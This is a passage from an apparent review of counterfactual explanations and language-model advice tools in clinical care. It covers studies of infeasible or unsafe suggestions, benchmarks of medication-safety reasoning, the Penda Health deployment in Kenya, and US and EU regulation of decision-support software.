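Clinicians could instead mark a sample of suggestions as possible or impossible, and a program could learn from their answers. This would probably work for obvious cases, which are also the easiest to write as rules, but Lenatti and colleagues' survey suggests it would be less reliable for the others. Seven clinicians split four to three over one man's targets, and all seven accepted a fall in HDL, which a program trained on their answers would have learned to accept too.

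### What fixed features hide

A model can still use a feature that its counterfactuals aren't allowed to change. In the hepatitis C study, age was among the four most important features for identifying hepatitis in all three tree-based models, by SHAP score. Because DiCE couldn't change age, no counterfactual mentions it. A doctor who saw only the counterfactuals could conclude that the predictions depended on blood tests alone.

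This matters most for features such as ethnicity. The law school counterfactuals that included "and you were white" were useless as advice, but they showed that the model used race. If a developer had held race constant from the start, the counterfactuals would not have shown this.

The usual solution is to run the search twice, with limits for the clinician and without them for the auditor. Cheon and colleagues offer a more precise check that removes one limit at a time and measures how much easier the wanted prediction is to reach. For the patient awaiting surgery, the allowed changes are a fall in BMI of 0, 1 or 2 points, and none clears the flag. If the auditor also allows age to fall by 0 to 5 whole years, 5 of the 18 combinations clear it. The share rises from 0 to 28%, so the auditor can see that age is a large part of what keeps the flag on. The same check on ethnicity would show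 whether a flag depends on it.

Clinicians also need some of this information. An explanation for the 60-year-old could include a BMI target and a note that age contributes most to the score and can't be changed. Without that note, a 70-year-old who gets a BMI target of 20 might think their weight is the main reason for their score.

### Allowed changes that do no good

Extra limits can remove some useless suggestions. A rule that bilirubin may only fall would have blocked one of the strange counterfactuals in the hepatitis C study. For markers that are harmful at both extremes, a developer could use the laboratory's normal range as the limit. But a counterfactual in which every marker moves in the right direction still doesn't include a treatment, and patients can't lower their bilirubin at will.

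A suggestion to lower delivered oxygen meets every kind of limit, since staff can lower it and the suggested setting is within the normal range. A developer could still hold the setting constant because it is a treatment the staff have already chosen. The search would then have to find other ways to lower the score, such as a slower heart rate and slower breathing, which nurses can't set directly and which drugs can produce without curing the illness. To find a change that would help the patient, the developer needs a causal model of what each action does, as in the recourse methods that aim to improve the outcome.

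## Language models that advise clinicians

A counterfactual search can only suggest changes to columns in the data, so a developer can rule out changes to age by holding that column constant. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text in response to text, and its suggestions aren't limited to a set of columns. Given a clinician's notes on a patient, it may propose a diagnosis, a drug, a scan and a referral in one paragraph. It can suggest anything people have written about in medicine, so nobody can review its possible suggestions in advance and block the ones a particular clinic can't carry out.

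The reasons a language model gives for its advice are also generated text. If it writes that a patient needs a lower dose because of poor kidney function, it might still have suggested the lower dose for any patient. To find out, someone has to change the kidney function in the notes and ask again.

Clinicians do act on such advice. At two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients after feedback from a language model, according to *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

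### Advice a clinic cannot carry out

The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In 2024 Penda added a button to its record system that sent visit notes to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and returned advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) analyses eight months of use and the views of 42 staff. One clinician found the tool generally accurate but said it sometimes recommended drugs that aren't available in Kenya, or tests that clinics of that size don't usually do. Others said it misidentified medicines, for example by classifying a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

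Clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, so the ratings alone would hardly have revealed these problems. The interviews can't show how common the problems were.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and judged seven responses poorly suited to the patient's circumstances or the available resources. In 1,153 records they saw no constraint that called for adapting the advice. But a patient's notes rarely mention what the clinic lacks, so the reviewers may have missed some suggestions that staff couldn't follow. One response treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

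Inadvisable suggestions were more common than unworkable ones. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, most often an inappropriate drug, and clinicians adopted 67 of them fully or in part. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

Penda then rebuilt the tool so that it checks every visit automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The new version runs on GPT-4o, and its prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request, describes Penda's clinics and summarises clinical guidelines. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians' feedback helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests its clinics don't have. In a study of 39,849 visits, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment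 errors than those without it.

A later randomised trial of this version enrolled 9,691 patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, not a significant difference. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The researchers expect newer models to do better than GPT-4o.

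An instruction in a prompt, like a penalty in a counterfactual search, makes a suggestion less likely but doesn't block it. A model told "This clinic has no CT scanner" is less likely to suggest a CT scan but can still suggest one. Someone also has to think of each instruction, and Penda learned which ones it needed from its clinicians' complaints.

Another option is to train a model on what local doctors prescribe, which should make it less likely to recommend unavailable drugs. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) takes this approach but warns that the model may learn local shortages along with local judgement. If a clinic's doctors prescribe an older epilepsy drug because the better one is too expensive, the model could keep recommending it after the better one becomes affordable. The study also proposes sending cases to a specialist when the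 model's confidence is low, which only helps clinics that can reach one.

Common ways of scoring these models can hide the problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) compares models' advice with published guidance, but acknowledges that good care often departs from it because of local resources or patients' preferences. A model that recommends the standard scan would score well even if the nearest scanner were a day's journey away. *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans* similarly points out that a medically sound referral plan for a child with asthma can be of little use to the family if it offers only generic advice on how to reach a specialist.

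### Applying a rule and withdrawing it

Many medical rules apply only to some patients. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether language models take account of this. The researchers collected medication-safety rules from sources such as the American Geriatrics Society's list of drugs that are risky for older people, and wrote 467 multiple-choice questions about invented patients. Of these, 284 were guideline questions, which ask what the rule requires for one fixed patient. The other 183 were counterfactual questions, which change a detail such as age or kidney function so that a rule starts or stops applying. Most of the counterfactual questions came in matched pairs, and each model answered the two questions in a pair separately, with no indication that they were linked.

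All 28 models did worse on the counterfactual questions than on the guideline questions, averaging 45.1% versus 63.6%. They answered both questions in a pair correctly only 20.0% of the time.

| Model | Guideline questions | Counterfactual questions | Rule starts to apply | Rule stops applying | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |
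| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 44.8% | 63.4% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |

The pairs matter because a model can get half of the questions right without using the patient's details. A model that warns about a drug whenever its name appears will be right about every patient who should avoid the drug and wrong about every patient who can take it. It would score 50% on the questions and 0% on the pairs.

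Most of the models lean toward applying a rule even when it doesn't apply. They were right 57.7% of the time when a changed detail made a rule apply and 37.1% when it made the rule stop applying, and 25 of the 28 showed this gap. In one example, the rule is to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. The patient is 73 with a clearance of 52, so the rule doesn't apply. The medical model Lingshu-32B noted the 52 and identified the right answer, that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose, but then wrote that tramadol can build up in people with moderate kidney problems and chose tramadol.

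An unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a missing one, but this patient's pain was already poorly controlled, and a lower dose would make it worse. Clinicians who see many irrelevant warnings may also start to ignore them, as Penda found when its early alerts went off too easily.

The models miss warnings too. On average they failed more than four in ten questions where a rule had started to apply, although the scoring gave no credit for partly correct choices. *RxEval* (2026), a test based on prescriptions from a US hospital, found that leading models sometimes overlook allergies in the patient's record. That error resembles the beta blocker suggested to someone with asthma, except that here the model had the information.

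The benchmark also shows that a model's explanation can mention a detail that did not change its choice of drugs. Hou and colleagues examined wrong answers to questions in which a rule had stopped applying. The model's explanation mentioned the changed detail in 85.6% of these answers, but the model chose the same drugs as before in 69.8%. A doctor who reads "creatinine clearance of 52" in an explanation will naturally assume that the number affected the advice.

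Medical training helps but doesn't remove the gap. Google built MedGemma 27B by further training its general model, Gemma 3 27B, on medical material. MedGemma scored 51.4% on the counterfactual questions, compared with Gemma's 33.3%. It was still right only 32.4% of the time when a rule had stopped applying.

The 28 models came out between 2024 and 2026, and newer ones may do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro got both halves right in 20.2% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 48.3% and was slightly better at withdrawing rules than at applying them. But GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an update improves this ability.

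### Evidence with the treatment replaced

Developers often try to make medical advice more reliable by giving the model documents to work from, such as guidelines or trial reports. This helps only if the model can tell when a document makes no sense. In January 2026, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues tested this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, using 203 questions from published reviews of clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, and comes with the trial reports needed to answer it.

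The researchers then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports with an invented word, a real treatment for something else, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. This produced 809 altered questions. The models could always answer "uncertain".

Without the reports, the models sometimes chose "uncertain" for the absurd treatments. With the reports, they mostly answered as they had for the real treatment. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers rose by 13 percentage points or more. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses did not indicate that anything was wrong. One model, asked about trials of a ladder, set out to compare the "ladder arm" with the control group. Another suggested that "SIM card" might mean some kind of flat, absorbable material.

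The nine models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Llama 4 Maverick, two versions of OLMo 3, Qwen2.5 7B and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model. All date from 2024 or 2025. Several are small, but the largest did no better than the smallest.

Mo and colleagues would expect a healthcare provider to question the false trial reports, though they accept that models should usually stick to the documents they receive. One could also defend the models because the questions ask what the trials found, and a model can summarize a false report faithfully. A real document is unlikely to recommend mustard gas. More likely errors are a guideline written for a different kind of patient or a drug name that the software has misread, like the Kenyan cough syrup. Most of the models didn't question the ladder, which is easier to notice than these errors.

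Mo and colleagues also tried two remedies on two of the smaller models. In one, a separate model flagged implausible evidence before the main model answered. In the other, the main model first answered from its own knowledge and then received the reports. With either remedy, the models were somewhat more likely to remark on the problem but still tended to accept the evidence.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

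A clinician can ask a language model for a counterfactual in plain words, such as "What would have to be different for you to recommend the other drug?" Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well six models answer such questions, using 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. After a model had answered a question, they picked a different answer from the list and asked the model to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that answer correct. The model then answered the altered case. The counterfactual counted as valid if the model switched to the chosen answer and the change to the case was small and plausible.

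Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. Of the 672 failures, 385 changed the case without changing the answer, 175 changed too much, 104 merely restated the new answer, and 8 were unreadable.

| Model | Correct answers | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
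| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

The more common failure can badly mislead clinicians about what a model's advice depends on. They may read, for example, that a different blood result would have changed the advice when it wouldn't have. Software can easily catch this failure by giving the altered case back to the model, as these researchers did.

The study probably makes the models look worse than they are. The researchers took the first different answer on the list as the target, and it may be impossible to get some of those answers with a small change. In one case, a 24-year-old man appeared to have Crohn's disease, and the target was a finding less specific to it. GPT-4o mini changed the patient's sex to female, and the answer stayed the same. The researchers also used language models, mostly GPT-4o mini itself, to judge whether each change was plausible,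 and no clinician checked the results. The six models are from 2024 to early 2026, and none was among the strongest available.

The automated judge gave the change of sex 5 out of 5 for plausibility, although nobody could make that change. A valid counterfactual in this study may also be useless as advice. In one, the right dose of the blood thinner heparin rises from 1,500 to 3,000 units if the patient weighs 100 kg instead of 50 kg. This correctly explains how the dose depends on weight, and no doctor would read it as advice to change the patient's weight.

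Purkayastha and colleagues also added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to the start of each case, which changed 20.3% of the answers. A developer could remove race from the inputs of a model with a feature list, but in free text it can appear anywhere in the notes. The figure overstates the effect of race and sex because the added sentence usually described a 45-year-old, even when the case was about a 25-year-old woman, and because the models ran at a setting that makes answers vary somewhat between attempts.

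### Checking the advice with rules

Language models can also make counterfactual explanations more useful. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot that discusses a user's risk of heart disease. A neural network predicts the risk, and DiCE searches for counterfactuals among the features people can change. GPT-4 Turbo then turns the results into advice and answers questions. If the user says that a suggestion is impractical, the chatbot looks for another. Users can therefore tell it about personal limits, such as a bad knee, that no developer could list in advance.

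The researchers recommend a rule-based check between the search and the conversation. Their example is a young, overweight patient at high risk of diabetes, for whom a search might suggest less exercise. A list of fixed features wouldn't block this suggestion, because the patient can change how much they exercise, but a rule that rejects any decrease in activity for overweight patients would block it.

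They also recommend asking a language model to judge whether each remaining suggestion is feasible for this person. That could catch problems nobody wrote a rule for, but it shouldn't replace the rules, because the judge described earlier gave full marks to a change of sex. The model's instructions would have to cover whether this patient can make the change, not only whether the result is realistic.

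There is little evidence that the check works. The exercise example is hypothetical, and the researchers didn't compare the chatbot with and without the rules. The 34 participants were members of the public acting as patients. Most completed the tasks, such as finding ways to lower a sample patient's risk (32 of 34). But only about 29% of those new to chatbots used the charts to check the advice, compared with 65% of those who had used chatbots before. If the check missed a bad suggestion, many users would probably accept it.

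Rules are easy to apply in this chatbot because the suggestion starts as a number in a column, and the language model only puts it into words. When a language model writes advice directly from a patient's notes, a program first has to work out which drug, dose or test the text recommends. A developer can make this easier by having the model fill in a form. Penda's tool already returns its output in a fixed format, so adding separate fields for the drug and the test would be a small step. A program could then check the drug against the clinic's stock list and the patient's allergies, and the test against the list of tests the laboratory runs. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, these checks would be a hard constraint.

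A program is also good at the task the 28 models did badly. It would always compare the tramadol patient's kidney result of 52 with the threshold of 30 and drop the warning. Hou and colleagues used simple programs to write their questions and answers from a table of rules, so a program with the same table and the patient's details in structured form could answer all of them. Real patients are harder because the latest kidney result may be missing or may appear only in a scanned letter.

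Rules alone cover too little of medicine. Before Penda used language models, it had written decision trees, and within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90%, with help from other quality improvements. But the trees covered only some common conditions, and Korom and colleagues write that such systems struggled with the variety of patients the clinics see each day. A language model can respond to any of those patients, and rules can check the parts of its advice covered by a list. The lists need upkeep, since a drug may run out and a program using the previous day's list would still allow advice to prescribe it.

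## How such tools are presented, tested and regulated

Limits on the search and checks on the text remove some bad suggestions before a clinician sees them. The rest reach the screen, and their wording affects whether a nurse reads "less oxygen" as a fact about the software or as an instruction.

### Wording and layout

An explanation is harder to mistake for advice if it describes the software ("The software would give a lower score if the record showed less oxygen") rather than the patient ("With less oxygen, this patient's risk would be lower"). Similarly, Brankovic and colleagues, who developed the checklist CLIX-M, want developers to state explicitly that an explanation without a causal basis cannot guide the choice of an intervention. This warning has to appear in the explanation itself. A notice in the manual would do little, since doctors who open an explanation may look at it for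 only a few seconds. No experiment described so far has compared the two wordings, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

Even specialists describe counterfactual explanations as advice. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, held four workshops on explanations with clinicians, regulators and data scientists. In the resulting paper, *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the agency, write that counterfactual explanations "offer recommendations on how to get the desired result". A ward nurse with no training in machine learning can hardly be expected to separate explanation from advice when these specialists did not.

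A screen can also keep what the model used apart from what someone could change. For the 60-year-old with a BMI of 30 who has surgery in twelve weeks, it might look like this:

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Risk 60%, flagged because it is 50% or more |
| What the model used | Age 60 (the larger contribution), BMI 30 |
| What could change before surgery | BMI, to 28 at the lowest |
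| Effect on the prediction | Risk 54%, so the flag stays on |
| What the model cannot tell you | Whether losing weight would make the operation safer |

Brankovic and colleagues advise showing clinicians only highly relevant, actionable variables and leaving others, such as length of stay, as optional context. This saves reading time but hides how age affects the score. It could also make a ward tool more dangerous. Most variables that staff can set directly are treatments, such as oxygen flow or vasopressor dose, and a model may use both as signs of severe illness. A screen that listed only those variables would give the most space to the most misleading suggestions. It would be safer to show treatment settings under "what the model used", with a prompt to check why the patient needs the treatment.

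The third row of the table depends on limits that somebody entered, which the stroke reviewers proposed and some search methods already allow. The screen should show those limits, who set them and when, because the limits go out of date. If the surgeon postponed the operation for long enough, a program using the old limit of 2 BMI points would wrongly keep reporting that no change works.

It may be better not to show counterfactuals in some settings. Brankovic and colleagues consider them impractical in intensive care, where they can overload a clinician who has to act quickly, but more useful where there is time to discuss what might change a patient's risk.

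### The software's record on similar patients

Clinicians also need to know how much to trust the prediction. In an experiment with 272 participants, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*) tested five ways of showing how well an AI performs. Stating its overall accuracy, which the researchers call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Showing how it performed on earlier cases similar to the current one did improve them, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

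Suppose a model is correct for 900 of 1,000 past patients, but for only 30 of the 50 who had severe chronic lung disease. Showing a doctor "90% accurate" beside the prediction for another patient with the disease is true but unhelpful, because the useful figure is the 60% accuracy for such patients.

The article is about physicians, but in its abstract Gurney and colleagues call the people in the study only "participants". They may not have been clinicians, who might already know which patients a tool handles badly. The participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the system. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn how far to trust a system through exposure to it rather than through explanations.

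To report the software's accuracy on similar patients, somebody has to decide which patients count as similar, and the figure is unreliable when the group is small. If the software was right about eight of ten similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

They would not expose a bad counterfactual either. The pneumonia model's predictions for patients with asthma would have looked accurate, because intensive care had kept those patients alive, and a doctor who relied on that record might have sent the next patient with asthma home. To judge a suggested change, the doctor would need to compare what happened to patients who made it with what happened to similar patients who didn't.

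### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers usually grade counterfactual explanations with scores that a computer can calculate. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that change the prediction. Others measure the distance from the patient's record and the number of features changed. Applied to the 60-year-old, with nothing held fixed, they give these results:

| Score | "Be just under 55" | "Have a BMI just under 26.7" |
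|---|---|---|
| Changes the prediction | Yes | Yes |
| Distance, in standard deviations | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Features changed | 1 | 1 |

The impossible suggestion scores the same as the possible one on two measures and better on the third. A high validity score mostly confirms that the search found records that change the prediction, which is what it was designed to do. A method could score 100% on validity with suggestions that nobody can follow.

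Researchers read clinical meaning into technical scores for counterfactual explanations, which show how a model's inputs could be altered to change its prediction. *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* (Mamun, Arefeen and colleagues, 2025) describes GlucoLens, which uses meal records, work logs and wearable sensors to predict whether a person's blood sugar will be too high after lunch. The data come from ten office workers and 159 lunches. The counterfactuals, generated with DiCE, all changed the prediction and altered two features on average. Mamun and colleagues write that such scores "suggest strong potential for clinical validity".

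The model's predictions were right 79% of the time. For a person whose data it had not seen, accuracy was 60%. This rose to 69% after the researchers enlarged the training data and moved two of that person's own records into it. A counterfactual that reliably changes a prediction is of limited use when three or four predictions in ten are wrong.

One of the printed examples gives two options to a person whose lunch contained 1 gram of fibre and who had spent about 9 minutes stepping. The first is 5 grams of fibre, which is easy to arrange. The second is about 39 minutes of stepping, but the system counts activity up to lunch, so someone who reads this as the food arrives is too late to do it. Validity, distance and the number of changed features don't measure whether an option is still possible. Mamun and colleagues do say the suggested interventions still need testing in clinical trials.

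### Asking experts to rate explanations

CLIX-M, published in June 2025, is meant to cover some of what such scores miss. Under its 14 items, developers report, among other things, what the explanations are for, whether they stay the same when the method's settings change, and how the leading features differ between right and wrong predictions. Clinicians rate relevance, coherence and actionability on separate four-point scales. Brankovic and colleagues advise against treating a total of the three as meaningful. This is sensible, because a high score for matching the doctor's reasoning could offset a low score for actionability.

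Developers rely more heavily on clinical ratings for counterfactuals than for attributions. They can sometimes compare an attribution with a known right answer, such as the area of a scan that contains the tumour. Counterfactuals are harder to check this way, so the checklist suggests concentrating on the clinical ratings.

The checklist defines an actionable explanation as one that lets the user take safe, informed and appropriate action, but the four labels on its rating scale leave out safety. An intensive care nurse could honestly give the top mark to a suggestion to lower a patient's oxygen setting, because the change takes seconds. Brankovic and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can appear actionable without being causally valid. Developers assess causal validity under a separate item, by measuring how well the explanations agree with a causal baseline, while clinicians rate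 actionability. A dangerous suggestion could therefore score badly on causal validity and still get the top mark for actionability. A hospital using the checklist could split the actionability rating into two questions: can staff do this for this patient now, and would you want them to?

Expert ratings are also fallible. In the diabetes survey, all seven clinicians accepted a target that lowered a woman's "good" cholesterol. Panels are also small. If a panel reads 50 randomly chosen suggestions and finds none dangerous, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of all suggestions are dangerous. Ratings therefore work best after a program has removed the suggestions that rules can catch.

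Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional. They plan to have a wider group of experts revise it and expect trials in several institutions later, so there is no evidence yet that it keeps bad suggestions from reaching patients.

### United States rules

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from US medical device regulation if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Finally, its maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on that recommendation when deciding about a patient.

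The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, this version replaced one from 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions are law.

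The FDA recommends that manufacturers meet the fourth condition by listing the inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, and alerting the professional to missing or unexpected data. In one of its examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason to add explanations. An attribution seems to suit this purpose better than a counterfactual, because the FDA wants the doctor to see what the software used.

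The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, increases when time is short. Its examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration, and the ward network from Chicago would very probably count as a device too.

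The FDA regulates software less strictly when the decision it supports is less urgent. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that otherwise meets the conditions and predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A model that scored patients weeks before planned surgery would probably be treated less strictly too. Counterfactuals may therefore reach clinics without FDA review in the same settings where patients have time to act on them.

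Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, so a chatbot advising the public on heart disease would be one. Under separate policies, the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk products.

Regulators are still developing rules for generative AI, including language models. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper seeking views on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI before and after they go on sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year and to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices.

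### European Union rules

In Europe, medical devices that use AI come under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. Manis (2026), in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l’intelligenza artificiale*, explains that the Medical Device Regulation starts from the purpose a manufacturer declares. A company that markets counterfactuals as personal health goals has declared a more ambitious purpose than one that offers them for checking a model, and should have to prove more.

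The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and choose to disregard that output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

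These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The previous date was August 2027. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, which includes sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients.

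The 2028 date may not apply to medical devices. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of the device rules could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Some of its members assess such products, so they may have a commercial interest in the outcome. The European Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

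### No rule that the action be possible

Neither regime specifically requires that a suggested action be possible for the patient. The four American conditions concern the software's inputs, its user and whether that user can review its reasoning. A tool could meet all four, fully disclose its data and methods, and still suggest an impossible change to a doctor, such as lowering the patient's age.

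The American guidance comes closest to addressing the problem in its examples about drugs. In one, a tool that ranks treatments for depression remains a device, partly because it leaves out warnings and contraindications. Software that alerts a doctor not to prescribe certain beta blockers to a patient with asthma can fall outside device regulation, so a company could sell such a check without asking the FDA first. For software that does count as a device, reviewers consider safety and effectiveness and could object to a harmful counterfactual, but the guidance gives them no test for one.

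Article 9 of the EU's AI Act is more general, requiring manufacturers of high-risk systems to address the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is easy to foresee clinicians mistaking a counterfactual for advice, since the same mistake appears in published medical papers. A regulator could therefore expect the manufacturer to block or reword harmful suggestions. No official text states this explicitly, and the duty will apply no sooner than the others.

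Otherwise both regimes depend heavily on the professional who reads the output. This gives weak protection against bad suggestions that look reasonable, because clinicians tend to notice bad advice only when it is extreme.

### Who answers for a bad suggestion

Clinicians expressed unease about this role in Dutch interviews from 2024, which Mingels and Penders reanalysed. The clinicians reported limited legal, organisational and structural support for dealing with uncertainty or errors when they use AI. Some had worked out what a system was good for by trying it in practice. The AI experts in the same study focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, which were not what the clinicians most wanted to know. The interviews included eight clinicians from one country, too few to establish how common these concerns are.

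The British workshops raised a similar concern from a legal perspective. Alattal and colleagues report that explaining individual predictions increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy in a pilot study, but that over-reliance on the AI's suggestions raises safety concerns. They recommend training.

If a nurse turns down a patient's oxygen after reading a counterfactual and the patient deteriorates, the manufacturer can point to a label that describes the text as an explanation of the model. The hospital can point to its policy that clinicians make the decisions. The label protects patients by discouraging this mistake, but it also protects the company when someone makes it anyway. A nurse who ignored the whole alert because the suggestion looked absurd would be no better protected from blame if the alert turned out to be right.

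Investigators of either case would need to know what the nurse saw. Software that generates a new explanation each time may not be able to reproduce it. The hepatitis C search, for example, gave different counterfactuals on different runs. The hospital would have to store the text as displayed and the limits in force at the time.
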